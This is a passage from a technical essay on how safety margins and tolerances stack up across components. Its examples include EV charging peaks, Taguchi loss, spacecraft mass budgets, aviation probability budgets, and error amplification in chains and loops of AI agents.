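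Other branches of engineering openly rely on extremes not coinciding. The Eurocodes, Europe's common standards for structural design, let engineers take one variable load, such as snow, at its full value and reduce the loads that accompany it, typically to 60% for wind. Electricity networks rely on this even more. Planners calculate a *coincidence factor* by dividing the highest demand of a group of homes by the sum of the homes' individual peaks (its inverse is the *diversity factor*). If 100 homes each peak at 10 kW and the coincidence factor is 0.30, the street needs a supply of 300 kW, not 1,000 kW. The planners knowingly let the component limits add up to more than three times the system limit, which works because people cook, wash and heat at different times.

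Unlike snow and wind, household electricity demand is increasingly scheduled by software. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) simulates homes whose electric cars charge when power is cheapest. As the share of such homes grows, the coincidence factor over the busiest 1% of hours rises from 0.30 to 0.66. At 0.66, the street of 100 homes would need 660 kW, even if no home's own peak had changed.

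In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) recorded electric car charging in 96 British homes where a control service shifted charging to the cheap hours of each home's tariff, typically 23:30 to 05:30. They fed the data into simulations of two neighbourhoods, with 120 and 205 homes, and varied the share of homes with an electric car. A new peak appeared at about one in the morning. It was about as high as the usual evening peak when 20–30% of homes had an electric car, and beyond 30% it reached between 2.4 and 4 times the evening peak. The cars' location on the network made almost no difference, which suggests that the shared timing caused the peak. The overloads occurred only in the simulations.

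Britain has tried to restore some of the lost diversity by law. The UK government's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require a charger, by default, to wait for a new random time of up to 600 seconds each time it starts charging or changes its rate. It must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds. Owners may cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply while the charger is providing certain balancing services to the grid. The rules cover most chargers sold in Great Britain for homes and workplaces since 30 June 2022. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' guidance for sellers, *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022), explains that without the delay, many chargers could switch at the same moment after a power cut or in response to a tariff, and the sudden change in demand could destabilise the grid.

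The delay helps against that danger. Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a report for the operator of Britain's grid, projects between 12 and 26 million electric vehicles in 2035. If just 2% of their chargers switched on together at 7 kW each, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 GW. Spread evenly over ten minutes, the same increase would be 3 to 6 MW a second. Sygensys accepts that randomising makes the jumps more gradual, but warns that price-driven charging could still produce rapid ramps of several gigawatts.

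The delay does much less for the cable in the street. Suppose that every car needs three hours to charge. Ten minutes after the cheap period begins, all of them are charging, and they continue together for nearly three hours, so the peak is as high as it would have been without any delay. Halving the peak would require spreading the starting times evenly over six hours. The random delay helps only with the limit on how fast demand changes. The same regulations also require a charger's default settings to avoid charging from 4 pm to 10 pm on weekdays, unless the charger comes with its own tariff or service agreement, so cars plugged in after work will tend to start together later in the evening.

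The safeguard has also had a loophole, because some firms read the owner's right to cancel the delay as permission to offer a permanent off switch. In its consultation on the *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), the government proposed limiting each cancellation to a single event and requiring heat pumps and home batteries to have similar delays.

Common signals don't always produce a peak, however. The simulated peaks arise when cars follow a price that doesn't respond to their own demand. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* also models a wholesale price that rises as more cars charge, and finds that this feedback limits the peaks on local networks. Crowded hours stop being the cheapest, so the software shifts some of the charging to other hours. But the price is national, so it reflects the load on a local network only to the extent that local and national demand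 rise together. A street with unusually many electric cars could still overload its cable when the country as a whole has spare power.

### Incentives and the case for aiming at the target

A machinist can put a shaft that is slightly too thick back on the lathe but has to scrap one that is too thin, so it makes sense to aim a little above the nominal diameter. For holes it makes sense to aim a little below, because a drill can enlarge a hole but not shrink it. Suppose a drawing calls for a shaft of 20.00 mm and a hole of 20.10 mm, each give or take 0.05 mm. If both machinists aim halfway between the nominal size and the limit that leaves room for rework, the shafts average 20.025 mm and the holes 20.075 mm. This halves the average clearance, from 0.10 mm to 0.05 mm, before any random variation.

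Pass/fail inspection doesn't discourage this, because it counts every part within the limits as equally good. The engineers Genichi Taguchi and Don Clausing criticized this approach in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1990. According to a summary by Cannella (2001), they argued that factories pursuing "zero defects" settle for any value in the acceptable range instead of aiming for the target. In their view, any deviation from the target causes a loss, which grows with the square of the deviation.

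Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues illustrate this in *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering* with a resistor specified at 5 ± 0.1 ohms. If a resistor at the edge of the tolerance causes a loss of 30 cents, the loss in dollars is 30 times the square of the deviation from 5 ohms, measured in ohms. A 5.099-ohm resistor then costs 29.4 cents and a 5.101-ohm resistor costs 30.6 cents. An inspector accepts the first and rejects the second, although they are almost identical.

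Maghsoodloo and colleagues also compare two invented cable suppliers. None of the sampled cables is weaker than the specification allows, so ordinary inspection shows no difference between the suppliers. Using a version of the loss for qualities where more is better, they put the average loss at $3,855 per cable for the first supplier and $2,701 for the second, whose cables are mostly further above the minimum strength.

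For a quantity with a nominal value, the average loss is

k × (σ² + Δ²)

where σ is the standard deviation, Δ the mean shift and k a constant that converts the result into money. A supplier can reduce the loss by making parts more consistent or by centring them better, whereas passing inspection may require neither.

Taguchi's formula can badly understate the danger of stacking if a firm applies it to each component separately instead of to the whole system. In the earlier example with η = 0.25, each of the vehicle's modules averages 90 ms instead of 80, and its standard deviation falls from 13.3 to 10 ms. The sum σ² + Δ² for one module rises by only an eighth, from 178 to 200, but late responses become about thirty times as common. For the response time of the whole vehicle, the same sum rises from 889 to 3,000, because the five shifts of 10 ms add up to a Δ of 50 ms, which is then squared.

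Cannella also reports that Taguchi and Clausing preferred a process that consistently misses its target, even if its products fall outside the tolerance, to one that scatters products across the permitted range, because a single adjustment can correct a consistent error. This is sound advice for a factory that measures its averages and makes the adjustment. Until then, a consistent error is a problem for stack-up because it doesn't cancel across components.

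The squared loss may also misrepresent the harm that deviations cause. Maghsoodloo and colleagues calculate k from the loss at a single point, the edge of the tolerance, and many other curves pass through that point. The real curve may be nearly flat around the target and steep further out. A vehicle that responds in 450 ms is about as safe as one that responds in 400 ms, while one that responds in 510 ms may hit something. A quick response also does no harm, but a symmetrical loss would penalise a module for being fast. If small deviations are harmless, a factory that pays to eliminate them is wasting money. These criticisms are strongest where a product's quality depends on one part alone, and weaker in a long chain, where small shared deviations add up.

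A customer can reward suppliers for staying away from their limits without accepting Taguchi's exact curve. Samende and colleagues propose such a scheme for car charging. The network operator would assign a capacity for the period to each firm that controls a group of chargers, and would pay the firm most for keeping its demand between 40% and 70% of that capacity. A firm that exceeded its capacity could lose part of its payment. Firms would also earn a bonus for spreading their cars' charging more evenly over time. The researchers describe how the payments would work but give no measurements of their effect.

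## Dividing a system limit among components

A network operator has to decide how much capacity each firm gets before it can reward firms for staying below that amount. *Allocation* divides a system limit into component limits. Engineers start from the total and work out which tolerances would fit, whereas in a stack-up they add up known tolerances to see whether the total fits. When allocating a limit, engineers usually first set aside a *reserve*, a part of the limit that no component may count on, and then divide the rest.

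### Dividing 500 milliseconds

Suppose the vehicle's engineers can still set the limits of the five modules, and the modules no longer need equal time. The detector and the planner normally take 120 ms each, the predictor 80 ms, and the tracker and the controller (the module that issues the brake and steering commands) 40 ms each. The normal total is still 400 ms. The engineers keep 20 ms in reserve, which leaves 480 ms to divide.

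The simplest method gives every module the same limit, 96 ms. The detector and the planner would then exceed their limits on an ordinary image, while the tracker and the controller would have more than twice the time they normally need. Equal shares are also rarely the cheapest. In the cheapest 50-pound table, for example, the oak top was much heavier than the steel legs.

In a worst-case division, engineers give each module its normal time plus a tolerance, and the tolerances add up to the remaining 80 ms. If the tolerances are proportional to the normal times, each module gets 20% extra. In a statistical division, only the statistical stack has to equal 80 ms, so each module gets about 41% extra. A division that allows for mean shifts of a quarter of the tolerance falls in between.

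| Module | Normal time (ms) | Equal limits | Worst-case limits | Mean-shift limits, η = 0.25 | Statistical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 120 | 96 | 144 | 159 | 169 |
| Tracker | 40 | 96 | 48 | 53 | 56 |
| Predictor | 80 | 96 | 96 | 106 | 113 |
| Planner | 120 | 96 | 144 | 159 | 169 |
| Controller | 40 | 96 | 48 | 53 | 56 |
| Sum | 400 | 480 | 480 | 530 | 563 |

The limits in the last two columns add up to more than 500 ms, so engineers who choose them accept that some responses may be late.

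Under the worst-case division, a team has to show only that its module stays within its limit, and the module may use its full limit on every image. The statistical division roughly doubles the tolerances but adds conditions. Each module may average no more than its normal time, and its standard deviation may be no more than a third of its tolerance, which is 16 ms for the detector. The engineers can write both conditions into a module's specification and have its team verify them. But independence isn't a property of any one module, so someone who can measure all five together has to check it.

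If the conditions hold and the times follow bell curves, about one response in 11,000 takes longer than 500 ms. If each module instead averages a quarter of its tolerance above its normal time, the predicted response time is 501 ms. The reserve is then gone, and about one response in 650 is late.

Engineers can also size a margin from the probability with which they want to meet a limit. Guenov, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Margin Allocation and Trade-off in Complex Systems Design and Optimization*, express the relation as

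margin = F⁻¹(P) − y

where y is the nominal value, P is the required probability, and F⁻¹(P) is the value that the uncertain quantity stays below with probability P. With the statistical limits, the vehicle's total time has a standard deviation of about 27 ms. It therefore needs a margin of 62 ms to be on time in 99% of cases and 82 ms for 99.9%. For 99.9999% it would need 127 ms, more than the 100 ms that separates its normal time from its limit. Guenov and colleagues intend the method for judging whether an early design is feasible, and they exclude safety margins against very rare failures.

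Even in early design, the method requires a probability distribution that may not exist. In *An Assumption Network-Based Approach to Support Margin Allocation and Management*, El Fassi, Guenov and Riaz (2020) object that engineers often choose one arbitrarily when they lack knowledge. They propose linking each margin to the assumptions it covers and grading confidence in each assumption as high, moderate or low. A high grade requires plenty of reliable data, a well-understood phenomenon with accurate models, and broad agreement among experts. When confidence in an assumption rises, engineers reduce its margin. This approach records the reason for every margin, but engineers can't derive a margin in milliseconds from a grade alone.

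### Growth allowances and reserves in spacecraft

Every part of a spacecraft uses up some of the mass that the rocket can lift, and estimates of the parts' masses tend to rise during a project. Karpati, Hyde and colleagues, in *Resource Management and Contingencies in Aerospace Concurrent Engineering*, observe that almost all cancelled satellite programmes are over their mass limits, although some programmes over their limits survive.

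Their employer sets out how its projects should track mass in NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025). The scheme has four quantities:

- The *basic mass* is the current estimate, based on the latest design.
- The *growth allowance* is the increase that the engineers expect. The engineer responsible for each item estimates it from the type of hardware and the maturity of the design, and managers may not impose it from above.
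- The *predicted mass* is the sum of the basic mass and the growth allowance.
- The *allowable mass* is the limit, such as the capacity of the rocket.

The mass margin is the allowable mass minus the predicted mass, as a percentage of the basic mass. Goddard tells its engineers not to call it a "reserve", and Karpati and colleagues explain that people have used that word for several different things. But the margin Goddard requires for the whole mission is a reserve in the ordinary sense, because no subsystem may plan to use it.

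Suppose a rocket can lift a spacecraft of up to 1,000 kg, not counting the spacecraft's fuel. The spacecraft's basic mass is 800 kg and the engineers expect it to grow by 96 kg, so its predicted mass is 896 kg. The remaining 104 kg is a margin of 13% of the basic mass. This is too little at the system requirements review, where Goddard calls for more than 15%, but enough at the later preliminary design review, where it calls for more than 10%.

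| Project phase | Mass margin | Power margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-Phase A: concept studies | over 15% | over 25% |
| Phase A: concept development | over 15% | over 20% |
| Phase B: preliminary design | over 10% | over 15% |
| Phase C: final design and fabrication | over 5% at the critical design review, over 2% at the integration review | over 10% |
| Phase D: assembly, testing and launch | 0 | over 5% |

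The two columns aren't directly comparable, because Goddard divides the power margin by the available power rather than the estimated load. A 1,000 W power supply with an 800 W load has a margin of 20% by that formula, but 25% if engineers divide by the load. Karpati and colleagues report much confusion in practice over which denominator to use.

Required margins shrink because engineers replace assumptions with measurements. In *Managing assumption-driven design change via margin allocation and trade-offs*, El Fassi, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain that aircraft designers have to assume aerodynamic values before they have settled the aircraft's shape. If the values are too pessimistic, the aircraft is bigger than necessary, and if they are too optimistic, it may miss its requirements. Changing the overall design once the error is known may force the teams to rework every subsystem. A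 large early margin absorbs some of these errors.

Goddard applies the same principle to computers. At the requirements review, the flight software should leave 50% of its allotted processor time and memory unused. This required margin falls to 30% by launch and stays there because engineers will want to repair or extend the software in flight. For memory that nobody can rewrite after launch, the required margin falls from 50% to zero. For deadlines, it falls from 50% to 10%, where a processor that has 50 ms to respond to a signal and needs 20 ms has a margin of 60%. Goddard also tells engineers to consider which deadlines can occur at the same time.

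These percentages come from experience, which varies between organizations. In NASA's comparison of its own centres, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds many unprecedented systems, asks for a 75% margin when a project selects its processor but only 20% at launch. The high early figure can lead a project to choose a faster processor. Goddard treats its software figures as points at which a team should start a discussion, not as hard limits.

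A subsystem team can't draw on the mission's margin at will. Goddard's rules require each team to keep its predicted maximum within its allocation or, if it can't, to inform the project and start working on the problem. Karpati and colleagues describe a control board that formally sets the allocations. The board periodically reviews a list of threats, each with a possible mass increase and a probability. When a threat occurs, the engineers add its mass to the basic estimate and remove the threat from the list.

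The board can also move mass between subsystems. If a camera exceeds its allocation by 6 kg and a radio is 8 kg under its own, the board can give the camera 6 kg of the radio's share and leave the reserve intact. On Cassini, NASA's mission to Saturn, the instrument teams could trade their allowances on an internal market. Trades can also involve different resources. Guenov and colleagues describe an aircraft architect who finds that part of the structure would get too hot and reduces the margins on the electrical loads of nearby components to bring the predicted heat back within its limit.

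Such exchanges matter because growth in one place often causes growth elsewhere. Karpati and colleagues give the example of a telescope that weighs 1,000 kg by the current estimate but might grow to 1,250 kg. Its struts have to weigh 20% of what they carry. Struts sized for the current estimate weigh 200 kg and could break under the heavier telescope. If the engineers instead make the struts 250 kg, they won't have to redesign them if the telescope grows to 1,250 kg.

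### Budgets of probability

A limit on risk can be divided in the same way as a limit on mass, and aviation regulators have done this for decades. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, their figures date back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. It concluded that catastrophic failures of all those systems combined should happen less than once in ten million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

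The authority found it onerous and somewhat impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the probabilities. It therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 *catastrophic failure conditions*, which are states that would usually destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The guidance still includes the one-in-a-billion limit, which depends on the assumed number of failure conditions. An aircraft with 200 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have a combined probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷, twice the original budget, although every condition would pass its own assessment. The total could also fall below the budget, since many conditions may be far less likely than their limit permits. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed by the whole method, including its non-numerical parts, have proved acceptably safe in service. It warns that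 a calculation meeting 10⁻⁹ isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur, and that the values are not targets for accident rates.

The division works because of a simple inequality, the *union bound*. For two possible failures, A and B:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Adding P(A) and P(B) counts the cases in which both happen twice, so the last term removes them once. Without that term, the result can only be larger or the same, so P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B). To include a third failure, treat "A or B" as one event and repeat the step. For n failures with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this gives

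P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The union bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, so it does for probabilities what the worst-case stack does for tolerances.

Suppose that 200 AI agents each do one part of a job, and that a tester has certified each to fail on at most 0.1% of tasks. The chance that at least one agent fails is then at most 200 × 0.1%, or 20%. If the agents fail independently and exactly at the certified rate, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 81.9%, so the chance of at least one failure is 18.1%. The chance reaches 20% only if no two agents ever fail on the same job.

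If a job may fail in only 1% of cases, and one failed part is enough to spoil it, then each of 200 agents with equal shares of that limit may fail in only 0.005% of cases, or one task in 20,000. A tester needs 3,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate of one in 1,000, and would need about 60,000 to support a rate of one in 20,000.

A certificate can also be wrong. With 95% confidence in each, an agent just over its limit has a 5% chance of passing, so about ten of 200 such agents would pass. To be 95% confident that all 200 certificates are right, the tester can apply the union bound again and allow each a 0.025% chance of being wrong. Each agent then needs about 8,300 faultless trials for the original 0.1% limit, instead of 3,000.

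Positive dependence between the agents lowers the chance that any of them fails on a given job. In the extreme case, all 200 agents fail on the same jobs, so 99.9% of jobs have no failure and every agent fails on the remaining 0.1%. The table also includes a middle case, in which half of each agent's failures come from a common cause that disables every agent, such as an input that their shared model can't handle.

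| How the agents fail | At least one failure | Ten or more failures on one job |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 18.1% | about one job in 50 trillion |
| Half of failures from a common cause | 9.6% | one job in 2,000 |
| Always together | 0.1% | one job in 1,000 |

In all three cases, the average number of failures per job is 0.2. The safest case depends on the system limit. If a single failure ruins the job, the system is safest when the agents fail together as much as possible. If the system can repair up to nine failures but ten cause a disaster, independent agents are safer by a factor of billions. Certifying each agent separately doesn't show which of these cases applies.

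Aircraft are mostly like the system that can repair failures, because designers duplicate important equipment. The rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. If two control channels each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, well within the limit. But if 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that also disables the other, the probability rises to about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit.

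The FAA therefore warns that failures may not be independent in practice, and expects manufacturers to examine equipment installed close together, outside events such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres, and shared errors in design, manufacture or maintenance. Manufacturers also add up the probabilities of the different combinations of failures that could lead to one catastrophic condition, and compare the sum with 10⁻⁹. They then assess the systems of the whole aircraft together.

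### When every team adds its own allowance

Allocation can also be wasteful. If each team adds a safety allowance to a figure that already contains other teams' allowances, the allowances compound. If five teams in a row each add 20% to the number they receive, the last number is about 2.5 times the first. Brahma and colleagues point out that bought-in parts add hidden allowances, because suppliers don't always disclose their own margins. They may be protecting trade secrets or managing their own risks.

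Jones and colleagues identified a likely case of double counting in the British hospital with the oversized boilers. The contractors apparently didn't explain how they had arrived at the heat they asked for, so the hospital trust's designers assumed the figure included no allowance for a broken boiler and added a spare. The researchers estimate that heat escaping from the boilers and chimneys costs about £156,000 a year.

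The researchers also asked an experienced engineer how such systems become oversized. Designers calculate the heat a building loses in the worst case and leave out the heat that its people and equipment give off, although 4,000 people produce about 400 kW. If they need boilers of 1.2 MW and the manufacturer sells sizes of 1 and 1.5 MW, they take the larger. Guidebooks recommend further margins. Jones and colleagues list 10–15% for heat losses, 10–25% for boilers and up to 30% for plant in general. Multiplying the highest of these together gives 87% extra capacity before anybody adds a spare. The hospital was an extreme case, but other buildings have excess capacity too. In an older survey of 50 British heating, ventilation and cooling systems, which the researchers cite, 80% of the heating plant, 88% of the ventilation plant and every chiller had more capacity than the design required.

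Stacked margins are hardest to see when they pass from one kind of quantity to another. Karpati and colleagues describe such a chain in a spacecraft study. The communications team adds 30% to the expected data rate and chooses a bigger radio, which uses more power. The power team adds 30% to that consumption and chooses bigger equipment, which gives off more heat. The thermal team enlarges the radiator and adds a temperature margin, and the mechanical team adds an allowance to the radiator's mass. The heavier spacecraft needs larger reaction wheels to turn it, which use still more power. By then, nobody can tell from the wheels how much of their size comes from the first 30%.

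Some pile-ups are justified. In the telescope example, the struts need an allowance for the telescope's growth and another for their own, because growth in the telescope causes growth in the struts. Karpati and colleagues call a pile-up wrong when there is no such link. For example, if engineers expect the mass of an electronics box to grow by 25%, the power system doesn't automatically need 25% more capacity for it, because the extra mass might be shielding, which uses no electricity.

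Temperature records from seven Goddard missions suggest how much caution can accumulate. Thermal engineers predict the highest temperature by assuming simultaneous worst cases: the strongest heating from outside, the most degraded coatings, the highest power and the least favourable angle to the Sun. They keep this prediction at least 5°C below the permitted maximum. Karpati and colleagues report that readings from 209 sensors were at least 2°C below the worst-case prediction 95% of the time, and 16°C below it on average. One solar-panel sensor exceeded its prediction because of poor modelling, and actuators ran up to 2°C over theirs about 1% of the time.

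For another satellite, Global Precipitation Measurement, Goddard's engineers separated the effects of the worst-case assumptions. Together, the assumptions had raised the predicted temperatures of its electronics by about 12°C on average, and about 9°C of this came from assuming that the components gave off their maximum heat. Designing for such cases requires a larger radiator. The 5°C margin alone adds 0.3 to 0.7 kg of radiator for every 100 W of heat, and the larger radiator then needs 4 to 6 W more heating to keep the spacecraft from getting too cold.

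Karpati and colleagues conclude that Goddard could reduce its thermal margins without adding significant risk, and that the money saved might pay for more missions. The records support this, especially since most of the missions lasted longer than planned. They are weaker evidence about other quantities, such as mass, because a component usually survives running slightly hot for a few hours, but a spacecraft that is too heavy for its rocket doesn't reach its orbit.

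As a remedy, Jones and colleagues propose a margin register that records every allowance and the assumption behind it, and a systems architect who oversees the whole process. They found that no group in the hospital project could see all of it. El Fassi, Guenov and Riaz would also avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. Under their approach, the margin for an uncertain input should be applied to that input, and the margin on the result should cover only uncertainty about the calculation itself.

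A written rule may not stop engineers from adding unjustified margins. British industry guidance tells engineers never to add a margin without an adequate reason and a senior colleague's approval, but Jones and colleagues found that engineers largely ignore it. Oversizing protects designers from complaints and can increase their fees.

### Local allowances and central reserves

These failures raise the question of whether each team should keep its own spare capacity or the project should keep one reserve for all of them.

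A central reserve can protect the total mass as well as separate reserves do, with less margin. Suppose five subsystems of a spacecraft each need a 24 kg allowance to cover three standard deviations of uncertainty in their mass. If every team holds its own allowance, the project sets aside 120 kg. If the uncertainties are independent, a common reserve of √5 × 24, or 54 kg, gives the total mass the same protection. Goddard gives a similar reason for holding the margin for "unknown unknowns" at mission level, which is to keep the pool small instead of offering every subsystem more.

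The saving shrinks if the subsystems grow together. With a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, the common reserve has to be 80 kg, and with perfect correlation, the full 120 kg. Karpati and colleagues report that several resources commonly rise together, as growth in one subsystem drives growth in others. If a project sizes its reserve as if the subsystems grew independently, the reserve may run out when several teams need it at once.

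A central reserve also leaves less room for hidden layers. Karpati and colleagues write that "margin doesn't pile up", whereas the allowances of individual teams do. They recommend giving teams modest, realistic allowances and keeping the rest as margin for the whole system. A central reserve is also unavailable to developers who, like those working on the planner, would otherwise use up whatever their limit allows.

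One argument for local allowances is that the people closest to a component know the most about it. Goddard accepts this for expected growth, so the responsible engineer estimates it item by item. A team with its own allowance can also make small changes without asking permission or affecting other teams. El Fassi, Chen and colleagues describe margins as absorbing design changes, and once a margin is used up, a change in one component can spread to others. If a telescope gets heavier, a central reserve can cover the extra mass, but it can't strengthen struts that are too thin to support it.

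A control board that reviews its figures every month is fast enough for a spacecraft that takes years to build, but a vehicle that has 500 ms to respond would need software to release the reserve automatically. A central reserve is also a shared limit. If each of the vehicle's five teams assumes that its module may borrow the 20 ms reserve on a difficult image, the modules can together claim 100 ms.

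Goddard's combination of the two makes sense mathematically as well as administratively. Expected growth is like a mean shift, so pooling it saves no margin, and it may as well stay with the engineers who can estimate it best. A common reserve can cover the uncertainty around that expectation with less total margin than separate reserves, provided the subsystems are at least somewhat independent.

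## Errors that grow as they pass from one component to the next

When one of the vehicle's modules uses the 20 ms reserve, the response takes 20 ms longer, and the other modules' times don't change. An error in a module's output, however, can grow or shrink as it passes through the system, because each module turns the error it receives into a new one. If the detector places a cyclist half a metre too far to the left, the tracker calculates the cyclist's speed from the wrong position, the predictor uses that speed to estimate where the cyclist will be, and the planner steers around a spot the cyclist will never reach.

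Errors can travel in one direction, as in this chain, or circulate in a loop, where a component's output eventually affects its own input. Either way, the total error can be much larger than the sum of the errors each component introduces, even if every component meets its specification.

### Chains of components

Suppose that component k in a chain makes an error of at most εₖ (epsilon) when its input is perfect. Its *sensitivity*, Lₖ, is the largest factor by which it can magnify an error in its input. If eₖ is the error after component k, then

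eₖ ≤ εₖ + Lₖ × eₖ₋₁

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, use this relation for chains of trained neural networks. Substituting the formula for each component into the formula for the next gives a bound for the whole chain:

eₙ ≤ ε₁ × L₂L₃…Lₙ + ε₂ × L₃…Lₙ + … + εₙ

The error of each component is multiplied by the sensitivity of every later component.

A system that tolerates an error of 0.05 might have three modules in sequence, each of which adds an error of at most 0.01 and at most doubles any error it receives. The later modules can double the first module's error twice, to 0.04, and the second module's error once, to 0.02. With the third module's own 0.01, the total can reach 0.07, which exceeds the system's limit even though each module is within its own. Adding the three modules' own errors without accounting for the doubling gives only 0.03, which is within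 the system's limit.

The bound is still a weighted sum, like the one for tolerance stacks, but the weights now depend on other components. The first module's error counts four times because the second and third modules each double the errors they receive. The first module's developers can't learn this weight from their own specification, and it can change whenever another team replaces its module. The weights also affect which improvements help most. Halving the first module's error reduces the total to 0.05, whereas eliminating the third module's own error reduces it only to 0.06. If the third module passed errors on without doubling them, the total would be 0.04. The system's designers therefore need to know how much each module amplifies incoming errors, which a specification that limits only the module's own error leaves out.

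The table shows the bound for longer chains in which every component adds at most 0.01.

| Components | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 1 | Sensitivity 1.1 | Sensitivity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.03 | 0.033 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.061 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.57 | about 10,500 |

With a sensitivity of 1, the errors add up. Below 1, earlier errors shrink as they pass along the chain, and the total never exceeds a fixed value, however long the chain is. Above 1, the bound on the total error grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

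Many systems have more connections than a simple chain. If the third module also reads the first module's output directly, and doubles errors in that input too, the first module's error reaches it by two routes. The weight of that error rises from 4 to 6, and the total rises from 0.07 to 0.09.

Like the worst-case stack, the bound is usually cautious, but it assumes that the values of ε and L hold for the inputs a module actually receives. Rocha and colleagues emphasise that a trained network only approximates the relationship it learned, and that its errors can grow without limit outside the range of its training data. An upstream error may push a module's input outside the range in which testers measured the module's accuracy, where its verified limit no longer applies.

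### Sensitivities measured in language models

Language models often solve a problem in steps, and each step can read all the previous ones. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, measured how sensitive each step is to errors in the earlier ones. Because an error can reach a later step by many routes, they multiplied the sensitivities along each possible route and added up the products.

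Researchers trained three small models, with one to two billion parameters, to carry out procedures such as finding the shortest path through a network of ten points. They then compared the error when a model continued from its own earlier steps with the error when it was given the correct earlier steps. Over up to six steps, the gap between these errors grew faster than linearly with the number of steps, and the calculated upper bound on the gap grew exponentially. The bound was about 8 times as large as the real gap for one model, and between 100,000 and a million times as large for the other two. It can show that errors are growing, but it is far too loose to certify that a system stays within a tolerance.

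Li and colleagues also prove that simple models learning to improve an estimate step by step end up with sensitivities below 1, so errors shrink as the chain gets longer. A training method that keeps sensitivities low reduced the amplification in larger tasks by a factor of 3 to 8. It raised accuracy by 3.5% on average over seven evaluations, and by 8.2% on longer inputs. The experiments support the mechanism behind the three-module example, but they are not a case of margin stacking because the steps had no verified limits.

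### Loops and the small-gain theorem

Suppose a shop uses one AI agent to forecast demand and another to order stock. The ordering agent buys more when the forecast rises, and the forecasting agent treats larger orders as a sign of higher demand. A component's *gain* is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If both gains are 0.8 and the forecast is too high by 100 units, the ordering agent may order 80 units too many, which may raise the forecast by another 64. The next round may add 41, and the increases keep shrinking as the total forecast error approaches about 278 units.

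Control engineers have a general result for such loops, the *small-gain theorem*. If two components in a loop have finite gains and the product of the gains is less than 1, then a limited disturbance has a limited effect on the whole loop. In symbols, let γ₁ and γ₂ (gamma) be the gains, d the size of a disturbance, and e the size of the resulting error at the point where the disturbance enters. The error consists of the disturbance and whatever comes back around the loop:

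e ≤ d + γ₁γ₂ × e

If γ₁γ₂ < 1, this rearranges to

e ≤ d / (1 − γ₁γ₂)

Schuster (2024) gives a proof along these lines in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, lecture notes for engineering students. The full theorem also allows each component to have a fixed error, which the loop can magnify in the same way.

| Gain of each component | Largest magnification | Rounds until less than 1% of the disturbance remains |
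|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 230 |

Two components that each have a gain below 1 always form a stable loop, but stability only means that errors stay finite. If the shop can cope with errors magnified up to five times, the product of the two gains can be at most 0.8. Two agents with gains of 0.95 would each pass a test that requires a gain below 1, yet together they can magnify an error more than ten times.

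Operating near a limit is much more dangerous in a loop than in an additive stack. The last few milliseconds of a tolerance in a stack use up as much of the system's margin as the first few, but in a loop, raising both gains from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 2.5 to the magnification, and raising them from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 45. Small measurement errors near the limit therefore make the magnification very uncertain. If a tester reports that both gains are 0.95, give or take 0.04, the loop might magnify disturbances anywhere from 6 to 50 times. Errors also take longer to die out near the limit, so a new disturbance is more likely to arrive before the last one has gone.

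The small-gain condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. It depends only on the size of the returning signal, not its direction, so a safe loop can fail it. If the ordering agent's reaction lowered the forecast instead of raising it, two gains of 0.95 would roughly halve a constant error. One component may also have a gain above 1 if the other's gain is low enough, as with gains of 2 and 0.4, whose product is 0.8. *Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011), a chapter of a control engineering handbook, states that stable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable loop. Testing each component for stability on its own can therefore be too strict or too lenient.

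Applying the theorem to language models requires bounds on the gains, and *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) acknowledges that these may be difficult to verify for decisions that involve large language models. Its analysis covers a single agent, and it warns that with several agents the stability conditions may depend on quantities that different agents control. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, avoids part of the problem by treating a model's error as a disturbance from outside the loop. This works if the error has a known maximum size. If the model errs more when the loop feeds it worse inputs, part of its error belongs in the gain, and a calculation that leaves it out will overstate how stable the loop is.

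### The compounding model of agent pipelines

The three-module chain and the shop's loop are both margin stacking in the strict sense, because every component is within its limit. Most studies of chains of language-model agents look instead at outright mistakes that no sensible specification would permit, such as an agent reporting a wrong figure or choosing a wrong answer. These studies are good evidence about how errors travel between agents, but not about what happens when every agent is within its specification.

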